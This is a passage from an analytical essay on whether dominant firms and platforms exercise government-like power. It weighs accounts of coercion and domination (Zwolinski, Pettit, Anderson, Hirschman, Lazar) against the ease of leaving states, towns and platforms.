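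None of the three factors measures reach, so a ban that affects ten people scores the same as one that affects ten million. Someone who thinks a platform's size makes its decisions more serious must add a fourth factor and deal with the difficulties of adding up losses across people.

### What Rothbard's and Hale's followers could reply

A follower of Rothbard would object to scoring coercion at all. Rothbard denied that coercion is a quantity, and asked how anyone could compare degrees of it between different people. He also thought unjust coercion should be prohibited rather than minimised. Zwolinski accepts some mild coercion if it prevents worse coercion elsewhere, and defends both property and safety rules on that basis. Rothbard would say this licenses the government to rob one person if it does enough good for another. He could add that scoring only moves the moral judgment to a later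 step, since somebody has to decide which options are important.

The last point is correct, but Zwolinski can accept it, because he objected to a definition that settles the moral question in advance and can still make moral judgments when weighing the case. The objection to trading off is more serious, because many non-libertarians also think there are some things a government may not do to one person to benefit others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes such rights as existing before any government and limiting what it may do. If such rights exist, a low score for coercion isn't enough to justify violating them.

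A follower of Hale could be quite pleased that Zwolinski concedes that property is coercion and that the state backs it. For Hale's purposes in 1923 that was probably enough, because it means nobody can reject a minimum wage merely for interfering with a market that was free of coercion before. A follower of Hale might also dispute the claim that property works at a distance. Property law feels remote mostly to people who have somewhere else to sleep, but if a homeless man goes to sleep in an empty factory, the police will carry him out.

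The definition also has a gap that both sides can see without relying on Hale or Rothbard. A reader of *Are Markets Coercive?*, Zwolinski's summary of the paper on Bleeding Heart Libertarian, pointed out that a bandit who says "your money or your life" coerces his victim with no institution behind him. Zwolinski treats a mugger as a standard case of serious coercion in the paper, so he presumably didn't mean to exclude him. He could fix the definition by counting force as well as institutional power.

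His third factor, directness, is harder to repair because it covers both physical force and discretion. Forced labour is direct because someone controls the worker's body. The employer in the company town never touches anyone, but he scores highly because he can dismiss people and impose conditions as he pleases. A platform owner who can close any account without giving a reason uses no physical force but has wide discretion. If directness means force, the 0.2 in the table is about right. If it means discretion, the score should be much higher, and the platform would come out worse than the state whether we add the factors or multiply them.

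## The view that unaccountable power is the problem, in states and firms alike

Zwolinski's scale leaves it unclear whether a platform owner's discretion should count as heavily as force. Republicans in Philip Pettit's sense see discretion as the main problem, because they hold that a person is unfree when someone has unchecked power over her. They apply this to both government ministers and company managers.

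### A kind husband, a kind king and a kind employer

Pettit often uses the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald, a young banker, adores her and denies her almost nothing. He bans macaroons, but she hides them in her skirts. Prospect's *Just Freedom* agrees with Pettit that Nora is still not free, because she is in Torvald's power. The law and customs of the time let him take back whatever he allows her.

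The political theorist Robert Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, sets out Pettit's definition of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere with some of her choices at will, without being penalized by her or anyone else. Ulysses' sailors don't dominate him when they tie him to the mast, because he told them to do it.

A king might have the power to ban any book and never use it, and a mine owner might have the power to sack any miner for his politics and never use it. A writer could then publish a pamphlet against conscription, and a miner could hand it out at the pithead. Republican theorists say that the writer and the miner are still unfree, because the king or the owner could change his mind tomorrow. A court, a parliament or another mine down the road would help if it could stop him.

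Senator John Sherman drew the same parallel in 1890, when Congress was debating the Sherman Antitrust Act. He said that a people who rejected political kings "should not endure a king over the production, transportation, and sale" of necessities. In Mantzavinos's *A Dialogue on Republicanism* (2021), a student quotes Sherman in a conversation with a fictional Pettit. The student complains that republicans have neglected markets, and Pettit agrees. Mantzavinos wrote Pettit's lines, and the real Pettit read and approved them.

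Some philosophers measure freedom by how likely interference is, instead of whether it is possible. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, thinks that removing every possibility of domination is neither feasible nor desirable. Suppose the kind king has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of seizing a given farm, while honest but clumsy courts in a neighbouring republic have a 1 in 500 chance of wrongly taking a given farm. If only risk matters, the king's subjects are freer than the republic's citizens.

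Pettit reasonably replies that on this view people could make themselves freer by flattery. If a farmer can cut her risk to 1 in 10,000 by praising the king's poems, her expected loss falls to $10, but she is now behaving like a servant. Lazar could answer that the problem here is inequality, since he treats equality as a separate value from freedom. He and Pettit would then both condemn the king and disagree mainly about whether to call his subjects unfree.

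Many liberals could accept most of this. In Cato Unbound's *Liberal Republicanism, Moving Pictures, and Why Freedom Isn’t the Same as Goodness* (2010), Tom Palmer complains that Pettit's contrast between liberals and republicans ignores people who were both. Hayek's dislike of officials with wide discretion is close to Pettit's. Republicans differ from Hayek mainly in also objecting to any private person with similar discretion, whether or not that person controls something crucial to others.

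### Markets as a protection against masters

The classical liberal Gerald Gaus thought this view made republicans opponents of the market, because a rich person can always use her money to interfere with others and a shop that cuts its prices can ruin a neighbouring shopkeeper. But Pettit had already argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that under competition the neighbour can cut his own prices too, down to the competitive level, so he is not permanently at anyone's mercy.

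Pettit made a similar point about jobs in "Freedom in the Market" (2006). In a well-functioning labour market, he wrote, "no one would be at the mercy of a master", because a worker who suffered arbitrary interference could move to another employer. This is the argument from alternatives in republican terms, with the same exception for employers who act together. Pettit thought socialists had good reason to call nineteenth-century workers wage slaves where employers could jointly blacklist them and unemployment meant destitution.

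Pettit also holds that a market doesn't threaten freedom directly, because no other person's will sets its prices. *Republican Freedom* (2022), a book chapter, rejects this, arguing that if freedom belongs to persons and not to single actions, what should matter is whether a constraint makes people less fit to be held responsible for what they do, not whether anyone intended it. A miner whose town dies when the price of copper falls may be as helpless as one with a tyrannical boss. But only the miner with the boss has to watch someone's moods, and Pettit could say that this is the evil he means by domination.

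Taylor thinks Pettit should be much more enthusiastic about markets. He argues that under perfect competition nobody can interfere at will, because supply and demand set the price, or with impunity, because an employer who underpays loses his workers. He compares a competitive price to the rule of law because it is public and applies to everyone, though he admits that nobody enacts it and that it changes constantly.

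His example of the opposite case is Butte, Montana, where the Anaconda Copper Mining Company dominated the labour market. Suppose such a mine employs 10 people at $100 a day and would have to pay $105 to attract an eleventh. If it pays everyone the same, the eleventh costs it $105 plus $5 more for each of the other ten, or $155. So it won't hire an eleventh worker who would add $130 a day to its revenue, even though he would work for $105. The mine therefore leaves people without work, and those it employs know they have nowhere else to go. Taylor thinks this is how bosses once got away with beatings and sexual abuse.

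He wants the state to make leaving a job easier. It should break up employers' cartels, tell workers about jobs elsewhere, pay for them to move, and perhaps give everyone a basic income so that they can leave the labour market altogether. He would also end closed-shop unions and make it easy to fire people, because he sees a union with a monopoly as another kind of master. His book *Exit Left* (2017) extends the argument to abusive spouses and corrupt politicians. It claims that exit is the best protection against them and against employers, and that it also strengthens people's voice. His Niskanen Center essay *Commercial Republicanism* cites Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman with hundreds of customers is "not absolutely dependent upon any one of them".

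Taylor would rely on giving workers a voice only where real competition is out of reach, as it may have been in Butte. He is answering Nien-hê Hsieh, who argued that workers need a right to contest decisions inside the firm. Taylor worries that a state strong enough to police every workplace might itself become a source of domination. That worry is reasonable for detailed inspection, but less so for a works council, which doesn't need an inspector present.

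An employer keeps some discretion in any market, and Taylor defends this by comparing it to ordering *omakase*, the chef's choice, at a sushi restaurant. A diner who could eat elsewhere and chooses to trust the chef is not under his power. But whether the same is true of a worker depends heavily on the cost of leaving. If the fish is bad, the diner loses the price of a meal, say $80. A worker on $4,000 a month who quits and takes two months to find a similar job loses $8,000, so her boss can impose anything she minds less than losing that much.

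An unconditional basic income of $1,000 a month would make losing the $8,000 less frightening, but it wouldn't change the size of the loss, because she would get the income whether she stayed or left. Taylor also requires mutually understood rules that limit what the chef may do, so he doesn't rely on exit alone even in the restaurant.

### Governments at work

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks that most American workers are ruled by dictators at work. *Private Government* (Anderson, 2017) compares the modern workplace to a government that owns everything, gives almost everyone a superior to obey, can change its orders without notice, and may search people, read their e-mail and punish them for their politics. This government can't imprison anyone. Its usual punishment is exile, and people may emigrate, though nearly all of them end up under another government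 of the same kind.

For Anderson, government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish them for disobeying. It is private when the people who receive the orders have no say in them and no standing to complain. "Private" here describes how a government relates to its subjects, so an absolute monarchy is private in the same sense as a factory. Unlike the state-action doctrine, this definition judges states and firms by the same standard.

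Anderson describes how the Ford Motor Company sent inspectors to employees' homes without warning in the early twentieth century. Workers could get the wage of $5 a day only if they kept the house clean, avoided drink, took in no lodgers and didn't send too much money to relatives abroad. Modern employers usually intrude less, but she reports that only about half of American workers have even partial legal protection for what they say off duty.

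The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that a firm has any authority over its staff. They said an employer can fire a worker just as a customer can "fire" his grocer by shopping elsewhere. Anderson answers that this is like saying "Mussolini was not a dictator, because Italians could emigrate". She adds that bosses can cut pay, change shifts and humiliate people. She says workers who quit usually lose their claim to unemployment insurance, so quitting often hurts them more than it hurts the firm.

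The Mussolini comparison shows that a right to leave doesn't abolish authority, but not that authority stays as strong as before. Anderson accepts that the right can push rulers to behave better. If every Italian could have moved cheaply to Switzerland, Mussolini would still have given orders, but only to people who preferred his rule to Switzerland's.

Anderson's better argument is about the choices people have when they leave a job. She says that telling workers they can change bosses is like telling people in the Eastern bloc that they may emigrate, but only to other countries behind the Iron Curtain. She also imagines reforming the old marriage law, under which a wife lost her property and legal independence to her husband, so that wives could divorce at will and negotiate better terms before the wedding. A lucky few would escape, but the husband's rule would still be the legal default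 in every marriage. Similarly, American law lets employers fire people for almost any reason unless a statute forbids it, and competition between firms starts from that default.

She doesn't claim that firms are as powerful as states, since their punishments are milder and leaving a firm is generally easier than leaving a country. She would protect workers' ability to leave, for example by restricting contracts that stop them from working for a competitor. She would also add rules against arbitrary treatment, a workers' bill of rights and a say for workers in management, and she admires the way the German system gives them that say.

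### Does competition already discipline employers?

In his review for the Independent Institute, Michael Munger concedes that quitting is a weak threat when dozens of applicants are waiting for the job. He blames this partly on laws such as the minimum wage, which make jobs worth more than the market would pay, so a boss can be unpleasant without losing anyone. But he also lists firms that choose to pay above the market rate because training is expensive.

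Munger's main reply to Anderson is that she makes firms look worse by comparing them only with liberal democracies. He points out that the government is armed, and that a poor citizen finds it harder to leave the country than a poor worker finds it to leave her job. This doesn't fully answer her argument, since she accepts that leaving a state is harder. She chose democracies because they have found ways to make rulers answer to the ruled, and she wants to know why firms should be exempt.

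He also argues that if workers wanted a say as much as Anderson believes, some firm would offer it at lower wages and attract them. emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019) quotes the political philosopher John Tomasi making the related point that a person might reasonably prefer a higher wage under a boss to a lower one in a democratic workplace, and that a law requiring workplace democracy would take that choice away.

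Ford's inspections show the appeal of this reply. The $5 wage was about twice what the company had paid before, so a man who hated the inspections could earn an ordinary wage elsewhere. Those who stayed presumably thought the money was worth it. Anderson could say that Ford didn't need to inspect workers' kitchens to build cars, but Tomasi would answer that the worker could judge that for himself.

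The reply is weaker when workers don't know what power their employer has. Suppose a ban on political posts would bother workers as much as losing $5 a day. In a competitive labour market, a firm that announced the ban would have to pay $5 a day more than its rivals, and would drop the rule unless it was worth that much to the firm. But according to Anderson, most workers wrongly believe that their boss can't fire them for what they post on Facebook. Workers don't ask for extra pay to accept a power they don't know about, so a firm can hold that power in reserve without raising wages. Republicans worry about power held in reserve, even if it is never used.

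Contracts have the same problem. Ronald Coase, who founded the economic theory of the firm, wrote that an employment contract should state only the limits of the employer's power. Anderson answers that most people are hired without negotiating any limits. Munger concedes that workers discover what a vague contract means only after they have started.

The evidence on what workers want is also less clear than either side suggests. Anderson cites a figure that 85 per cent of American workers would like management and staff to run firms jointly, but it doesn't show how much pay they would give up for this. Munger infers from the scarcity of such firms that few workers care. Yet Anderson points out that American labour law, which bans company unions, also bans the cooperative councils common in Europe, so some firms may be unable to offer what their workers want.

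### The lazy monopolist

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman explained that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave (exit) or complain (voice). The possibility of leaving gives managers a reason to listen to complaints, but if leaving is too easy, the people who would have complained leave instead.

Hirschman had noticed this in Nigeria, where the railway kept giving poor service although lorries were taking its freight. The railway could count on public money, so losing customers did little to alarm its managers. The customers who cared most about good service were the first to switch to lorries, and those who stayed complained less.

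This led him to the "lazy monopolist", a firm that would rather be left alone than win every possible customer. Suppose such a firm has 100 equally profitable customers, and 10 of them make all the complaints. If those 10 find an alternative, the firm loses a tenth of its sales but no longer hears complaints. A little competition has then made things worse for the other 90, because the customers who pressed the firm to improve have left. A dictator may be glad to see dissidents emigrate for the same reason.

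So exit is a more reliable protection for people who leave than for those who stay. Friedman's churchgoing employer gives up his demand because he expects workers to leave, and everyone benefits. Hirschman's monopolist doesn't care enough about the losses to change. A real firm may resemble either, depending on how much it minds losing the particular people who can leave.

Loyal members stay in an organisation longer and try harder to change it, and Hirschman thought people become more loyal when they believe they have influence. A firm that wants patient customers therefore has some reason to give them a voice, though it must give up some control to do so.

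Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, apply his ideas to online communities. They distinguish speech that tries to persuade the people in charge from speech that binds them, such as a vote. Platforms offer many ways to persuade and very few ways to bind. Users can also easily leave a group, but someone who moves to another group is still using the platform, and the company may even learn something about her that is useful to advertisers. The company can therefore keep all its users even if it loses the argument in every group.

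Users can sometimes influence a company by protesting, even when it has no obligation to act on their demands. Reddit's chief executive left in 2015 after the site's volunteer moderators revolted together. The moderators had leverage because the site depended on their unpaid work. Most users of most platforms can't put that kind of pressure on a company by withdrawing their work.

### Lazar's case against relying on exit

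Lazar writes about "algorithmic intermediaries", the software through which people now deal with one another, including social networks, search engines, marketplaces and AI chatbots. He argues that the companies behind them govern their users, because they decide what users can do to each other. A common reply, the argument from alternatives, is that users who dislike the rules can go elsewhere, so those who stay have accepted them. Lazar thinks this is mistaken for several reasons, not all of which depend on how hard it is to switch.

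Staying on a platform shows consent only if a person has a reasonable alternative, so a choice between two awful platforms gives authority to neither. Most people can't give up such services altogether, so there has to be another platform that treats them properly, and Lazar concludes that we still need to know what proper treatment would be. He adds that if a good alternative were enough, a badly run platform could justify itself by pointing to a well-run competitor, while keeping its users and saving the cost of running itself well.

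If users could move their contacts, posts and audience to another platform instantly, Lazar's point about awful alternatives would still hold where every platform was awful, just as Anderson's would hold behind the Iron Curtain. But awful platforms would be much less likely to survive, because a better one could start without first attracting everybody's friends. The complaint about the badly run competitor would mostly disappear, since anyone who preferred the well-run platform would already be there. Lazar may also expect too much of a reasonable alternative. People can consent to eat at a restaurant even if no other restaurant meets the standards for a legitimate government, because they can also eat at home. If people could do without platforms just as easily, his argument would be much weaker.

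Another of Lazar's reasons is that some of what platforms govern belongs to groups. A person's refusal to share data achieves little if a company can learn the same things about her from other people's data, and no one can create a healthy public debate alone. Suppose 1,000 people can each join a service. Joining gains a person $1 but costs every other person one cent, perhaps in lost privacy. Each person does better by joining, whatever the others do. But if all 1,000 join, each gains $1 and loses $9.99, so everyone is $8.99 worse off than if nobody had joined.

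Free switching wouldn't help these people, because anyone who left would lose her dollar and still bear the $9.99. This part of the argument therefore holds if such effects are real and large. It doesn't follow that users should have a vote in running the service. A factory that pollutes a river does the same kind of damage, and most people would want a law against it rather than elections for the factory's board. The argument shows that individual exit is not enough, but it doesn't establish what else is needed.

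Lazar's last reason is that governing power raises questions about equality and collective self-rule as well as interference. An owner who tells users to accept his rules or leave puts himself above them, even if the rules are good, and people who live under someone else's rules are not governing themselves.

The point about equality seems to weaken as leaving gets easier. Shopkeepers tell customers to take it or leave it, but hardly anyone feels inferior to them, because the next shop is close. If users could switch platforms without losing anything, a platform's owner would be in much the same position. Someone could still object in principle to the owner's rank, but that rank would carry very little power.

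The point about self-rule is stronger, though it depends on whether people can leave together. If a whole community could move without difficulty, it could set up its own service and vote on the rules. If each member can move easily but they can't agree on where to go, they will scatter to places that suit them individually and lose the one they shared. That hardly matters for a chess club, but it might for the forum in which a country argues about politics, because citizens need some shared terms of debate to decide anything together. Friedman would deny that using a forum gives people any claim to run it jointly, and someone who agrees with him will not be persuaded by this part of the argument, however hard it is to leave.

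Lazar also warns that easy exit makes good government harder. Harassers punished on one platform can move to another that doesn't punish harassment and go on harassing people from there. But states have the same difficulty with people who cross a border to escape their laws, and few liberals would close the border for that reason.

Lazar would look at whether people can resist rather than whether they can leave. If they could challenge their rulers without suffering much for it and choose not to, that suggests some endorsement. He thinks laws have a rarely noticed advantage here. A government has to publish a law for people to obey it, and anyone can break it in public as a protest. Software can make an action impossible, often without people learning that it was ever an option. He concedes that states still have more power than these companies, since losing a Google account is much less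 serious than being sent to war.

### Votes and doors

Republicans thus agree with the argument from alternatives that being able to leave reduces a ruler's power, but they think other things reduce it too. The difference is easier to see if we sort rulers by whether people can leave and whether they have a binding say.

| | Hard to leave | Easy to leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding say** | Democratic state | Members' chess club |
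| **No binding say** | Dictatorship, company town | Corner shop |

Liberals usually compare the state with a corner shop, and the shop comes out better because its customers can walk away. But many liberals live in democracies, where the state must answer to voters and courts. If a large platform is hard to leave, it is like a company town, and the state comes out better because it faces checks that the firm does not. If a platform is easy to leave, it is like the shop, whatever its size.

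But an individual vote is a weak check. In an election with 10 million voters, one vote almost never changes the result, while a customer who walks out of a shop has solved her own problem. Friedman had this contrast in mind when he compared voters with men choosing ties. Pettit relies less on majorities than on the power to contest individual decisions. In Mantzavinos's dialogue, he wants many issues kept away from "the tumult of popular discussion" and praises tribunals and appeals boards, where a single person with a good case can win however outnumbered she is.

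Firms can set up tribunals too. Facebook created an Oversight Board to review its decisions about users' posts, and Lazar finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable. He still denies that it has any authority to govern, because Facebook set it up on its own. A republican might compare the board to an honest judge appointed by the kind king, which is better than having no judge.

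States can also offer some exit. Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, argues that citizens who can move between the parts of a federation put pressure on lawmakers, and that this sometimes works better than deliberation. Here exit supports voice, provided that some of the people who would complain stay.

A democracy is also accountable only to its electorate. By Anderson's definition, a state that gives orders to migrant workers and allows them no say is a private government to them, however well it treats its citizens. Platforms complicate this further because their users live in many countries. If the United States regulated an American platform perfectly, Americans would have a say in its rules through Congress, but a user in Nairobi would still be subject to rules made by the company and by Congress, and she can't vote out either.

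## How hard it is to leave a state

A person with no vote can still protect herself from bad rules if she can leave. The argument from alternatives depends on the premise that leaving a state is usually too hard to offer much protection. An older view was instead that people who stay in a country have agreed to its laws because they could have left.

### Consent by staying

John Locke held that nobody is born a subject and that only a person's own consent can put him under a government. Since most people never swear allegiance, he had to explain why they must obey. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he argued that anyone who enjoys any part of a country's territory tacitly consents to its laws while he does so, even if he only lodges there for a week or travels on the highway. The obligation ends when he leaves, and he may sell his land and join another commonwealth or found a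 new one with others in some empty part of the world. Express consent binds for life, so on Locke's account an immigrant who swears an oath of citizenship is less free to leave than a native who never promised anything.

David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that staying can count as consent only if a person thinks his allegiance depends on his choice, and most people think they owe it by birth. He added that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He compared this to saying that a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's rule by staying, though he "must leap into the ocean, and perish" if he leaves.

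Hume's ship analogy exaggerates what most emigrants face, since they lose a career or the company of their families rather than their lives. His point still holds, because staying is evidence of agreement only when leaving is a reasonable option. He granted that a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws gives the truest tacit consent. But he noted that even after someone emigrates, his old prince may still claim him as a subject. The United States does something similar today by taxing its citizens wherever they live.

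### How many people leave

Few people live outside their country of birth. UN DESA's *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025) puts the number of international migrants at 304 million, or 3.7 per cent of the world's population, up from 2.9 per cent in 1990. Far fewer move in any one year. APA's *Jährliche weltweite Migration hat sich seit 2000 fast verdreifacht* (2026), an Austrian news report on a study in *Nature*, gives about 35 million moves in 2023, or roughly one for every 230 people, up from 13 million in 2000.

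People may stay because they are content, so these numbers don't show how hard it is to leave. The polling company Gallup asks people whether they would move permanently to another country if they had the opportunity. Ray and Pugliese report in *Desire to Move Permanently to U.S. at New Low* that 15 per cent of adults, or about 900 million people, said yes in 2025. At the 2023 rate of migration, moving them all would take 26 years even if nobody else moved. The other 85 per cent are more like Olsaretti's Wendy, who lives happily inside the electric wire.

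Gallup warns, however, that people who say they would like to move do not necessarily plan to. In the European Union, 21 per cent say they would like to live in another country, though EU citizens already have the right to work in any of the 27 member states. Some presumably want to move outside the EU, but jobs, family or language probably keep many others at home.

Large numbers of migrants don't show that leaving is easy either. UN DESA counts 51.7 million migrants, one in six, who fled across a border to escape war, persecution or similar dangers. People leave when staying is worse than going, so a mass departure may only mean that life at home has become unbearable.

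### What it costs

The fees alone can take months of a worker's pay. According to the Migration Data Portal, migrants to Spain and South Korea have paid about one month's foreign earnings to get a job there, while low-skilled Pakistanis in Saudi Arabia paid about eleven months' earnings, or $4,400 at 2014 rates. Using a 2023 survey of migrants from the Indian state of Kerala, Irudaya Rajan and Akhil found a median cost of 2.11 months' pay. A quarter of the migrants paid more than 4.37 months' pay, and less educated migrants were more likely to face such high costs.

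Skilled workers going to rich countries usually pay a smaller share of their income, but Britain is an exception. The Royal Society's *UK immigration costs* (2025) puts the upfront cost of a five-year Skilled Worker visa at £12,451, including the employer's share and a health surcharge. The average for similar visas in 17 other leading science nations is £1,099. For a family of four, the UK cost can reach £29,711, of which the family may have to pay £24,186.

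These sums are well below the toy model's assumed $50,000 cost of emigrating, but they leave out lost careers, lost contacts and the years it takes to learn a language. They also apply only to people another country has agreed to admit.

### Another state has to say yes

A customer who leaves one bookshop doesn't need permission to enter another. Friedman's account of her freedom depends on the second shopkeeper wanting her money. Someone who leaves a state needs another state to admit her, but governments often don't want more residents, and their voters may want them even less. Changing jobs falls somewhere in between, since a worker can move to another employer only if that employer will hire her.

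International law has the same gap. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, but not to enter another. The Global Compact for Migration, which UN members adopted in 2018, respects what the United Nations calls states' sovereign right to determine who enters and stays.

The United States, the most popular destination in Gallup's poll, turns away nearly everyone who wants to come. Bier (2023), in *Why Legal Immigration Is Nearly Impossible*, counted 32 million people who had begun the legal process and 900,000 whom the country let in, or about one in 36. Reason's *The Vast Majority of People Who Want To Immigrate to the U.S.* quotes Bier's comparison of legal immigration to winning a lottery. In a yearly lottery with those odds, the average applicant would wait 36 years. In practice, the husband or wife of a US citizen has a much better chance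 than someone with no American relatives or employer.

A government can also withdraw permission that people have counted on. In January 2026 the State Department suspended immigrant visas for 75 countries. Together with an earlier ban, the suspension covered 92 countries and, as the libertarian Cato Institute calculated, half of all legal immigrants coming from abroad. A federal judge struck down the 75-country policy in August because it exceeded the Secretary of State's legal powers (Singh and Raymond 2026, *US judge strikes down policy suspending immigrant visa processing for 75 nations*). Two months later, thousands of applicants were still stuck abroad (Martínez-Beltrán 2026, *Court ruling fails to end wait for thousands of immigrants stuck abroad*).

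When governments each refuse the same person, the applicant is as badly off as if they had conspired, even if each decided alone, like the ten bookshop owners who wouldn't sell the pamphlet. Some people go without permission. The International Organization for Migration's *World Migration Report 2026* finds that closing legal routes shifts people onto more dangerous ones. The organization has recorded 81,912 migrant deaths since 2014, more than half of them by drowning, so Hume's image of the leap into the ocean was hardly an exaggeration for these people.

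### Towns as shops

None of this applies to moves within most countries. An American can leave Ohio for Texas without either government's permission. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout argued that local governments can therefore compete for residents much as shops compete for customers. Economists had worried that people would understate how much they valued a public service so that others would pay for it. Tiebout answered that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live.

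Suppose 200 households live in two towns, Northbridge and Southbridge, and schools cost $2,000 a year per household. A hundred households have children and value the schools at $5,000 a year, and the other hundred are retired and value them at $500. If a single government has to make one rule for everybody, it does best by running schools. Each family then gains $3,000, each retired household loses $1,500, and the total gain is $150,000. Now suppose Northbridge runs schools, Southbridge doesn't, and people move to the town that suits them. The families still gain $3,000 each, the retired lose nothing, and the total gain rises to $300,000 without anyone being outvoted.

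Moving costs weaken this a little. If it costs a retired couple $10,000 to move from Northbridge to Southbridge, they need almost seven years to recover the cost, and they may decide to stay and pay for schools they don't use. Tiebout's theory also assumes that people know what every town offers, that there are plenty of towns, and that nobody's income depends on where they live. The last assumption is far from true for most workers.

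Some people also cannot afford to live in the town they would choose. If Northbridge allows only large houses on large plots, this zoning can act like a border, and a poor family that wants its schools may never be able to live there.

### Voting with one's feet

The legal scholar Ilya Somin calls this kind of move "foot voting", and in *Free to Move* (2020) he argues that it often gives people more political freedom than the ballot. An American has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, so she has little reason to study the candidates' policies. When she chooses between two states to live in, she gets the one she picks, so she has good reason to learn about both. Somin wants to extend this freedom by loosening zoning rules and opening national borders to many more migrants.

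One of his main examples is the Great Migration, in which about six million Black Americans left the South between 1910 and 1970. Southern states kept most of them from voting but could not stop them from leaving. This is good evidence that leaving can help people who have no political voice. The migration did much less for those who stayed, since southern states kept legal segregation until the federal courts and Congress ended it, half a century after the migration began. Northern factory wages also drew many of the migrants, so not all of them moved because of state policy.

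Studies that isolate the effect of policy mostly concern rich people and taxes, and they find fairly small responses. *Millionaire Migration and Taxation of the Elite* (Young, Varner and colleagues, 2016) used 13 years of tax returns from all Americans with incomes of a million dollars or more. About 2.4 per cent of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the general population, and taxes had only a marginal effect on where they lived. In 2012 California raised its income tax on high earners by up to 3 percentage points. Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found that an extra 0.8 per cent of households in the new top bracket left the following year.

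A Californian with an income of $2 million faced at least $30,000 a year in extra tax, and could have avoided it by moving to Nevada. Nearly all such people stayed, which suggests that they valued their business contacts, friends or the sunshine more than the money they would have saved. So even the government of an American state can impose a good deal on people who are legally free to leave and can easily afford to. The sums are smaller for a cleaner who rents her flat, but she also has less saved.

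### Freedom as the absence of monopoly

In a 2009 post on Econlib, the economist Arnold Kling proposed defining freedom as "the absence of monopoly". He feels much freer at his supermarket than under his county, state or federal government, even though the supermarket holds no elections, because he can leave any item on the shelf or go to a competitor. He called voice "the last refuge of those who suffer under a monopoly". If people in China could easily choose to live under other governments, he would count them as free, even if those who chose the Chinese government could not vote or criticise it.

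One reader objected that a right to leave is of little use without somewhere good to go, and that people have so few states to choose from that states have the upper hand. Another replied that competition would produce better states. Competition improves grocery shops because anyone dissatisfied with the existing ones can open another. Locke's emigrants could found a new commonwealth on empty land, but governments now claim almost all land. Kling placed his hopes in charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws, and in settlements at sea.

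More damagingly, Kling's readers asked what would stop a government without elections from taking away the freedom to leave. Around three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. A grocer who is losing customers has to improve or close, but a government that is losing residents can stop them from leaving. Hume even thought a prince would be right to restrain his subjects if they were leaving in large numbers. A right to leave may therefore need voters or courts to protect it, in which case Kling can't do without voice.

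His definition also applies to firms, since a company with no competitors is a monopoly too. One reader wanted to narrow it to monopolies that governments enforce. Without that change, a small town may leave people freer than a global company does, because a tenant can move out of the town in a weekend but will find the same company in the next one. But she can usually stop dealing with the company without moving, so the town leaves her freer only if she would lose a lot by doing without the company.

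### Where the premise holds

| Government | What a person needs in order to leave | How well the premise fits |
|---|---|---|
| Town or county | A home she can afford nearby | Badly |
| State within a federation | A home, and usually a new job | Partly |
| National government in the EU | The same, and often a new language | Partly |
| Most other national governments | All of that, and another state's permission | Well |

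The table describes typical residents, but individuals differ a great deal. A surgeon with two passports can leave almost any country more easily than a poor pensioner can move out of her county. A constitution can't set different limits for each of them, so it makes sense to design the limits for people who can't leave.

The difficulty of leaving still doesn't explain the limits that liberals place on towns. The First Amendment forbids a town of 5,000 people to ban the pamphlet against conscription, just as it forbids Congress, although a reader could buy a copy five miles down the road or move there if she cared enough. Few liberals would relax the rule for towns. If they are right, the town's police or its claim to authority must justify the limit, because readers there do have alternatives.

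## How hard it is to leave a dominant platform

Companies have no police and usually claim no authority over anyone, so being easy to leave may exempt them from freedom-based constraints even if it doesn't exempt a town. Closing an account also doesn't require a visa, as moving to another country often does. If users can leave a platform as easily as customers can leave a shop, the argument from alternatives applies to the platform too, however many people use it.

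A great many people use the dominant platforms. Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports that Meta's apps Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp had an average of 3.64 billion daily users in the third quarter of 2026. That is about two and a half times the population of India, the most populous country. Meta counts each person once, however many of its apps they use, so someone who gives up Facebook for Instagram stays in the total. Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, reported about 1.4 billion monthly users for that app and its mainland version in late 2025. Among smaller networks, Snap had 477 million daily users and Reddit 116 million in the third quarter of 2025.

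These figures measure how many people use a service, but not whether they use it because they like it or because they can't leave.

### The case that users are free to go

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Corporate ‘Power’ Is Limited and Temporary* states the old argument simply. Amazon can't imprison anyone and Twitter can't fine anyone. Large companies have influence because customers keep choosing them, and customers can stop. A reader can switch from Amazon to Alibris, another online bookseller, at any time, and people who think Facebook suppresses their political posts can join MeWe or Codias, two much smaller networks. The institute grants that companies have real power but regards it as temporary and conditional, and thinks a law forcing them to serve people would be the real violation of freedom.

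David Henderson, who defended the Hollywood producers' right not to hire Dalton Trumbo, adds that rivals appear when a company behaves badly. Writing for the Hoover Institution, he describes his anger at GoFundMe, a fundraising site, for refusing to pass on millions of dollars donated to protesting Canadian truckers. GoFundMe at first planned to give the money to other charities, and agreed to refund it only after an outcry. GiveSendGo, a site Henderson had never heard of, offered to get donations to the truckers. He was also disgusted when YouTube took down an interview in which his Hoover colleague Scott Atlas criticised covid lockdowns, though YouTube later restored it with a disclaimer. He would still leave the choice to YouTube, and says that competition may be slow but is usually much faster than government.

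The third claim is that dominant companies eventually lose their position. Reason's *Warnings About Monopoly Power Are Right* points out that only 60 of the companies in the 1955 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, were still on it some six decades later. If companies dropped off at a steady rate, half of any year's list would be gone in about twenty years. That is fast compared with how long governments last, but slow for someone who has just lost her account. The companies that dropped off also include some that merged with others, and a merger doesn't release a company's customers. Social networks can fall much faster. News Corporation bought MySpace, then the leading network, in 2005 as part of a $580 million deal and sold it six years later for about $35 million.

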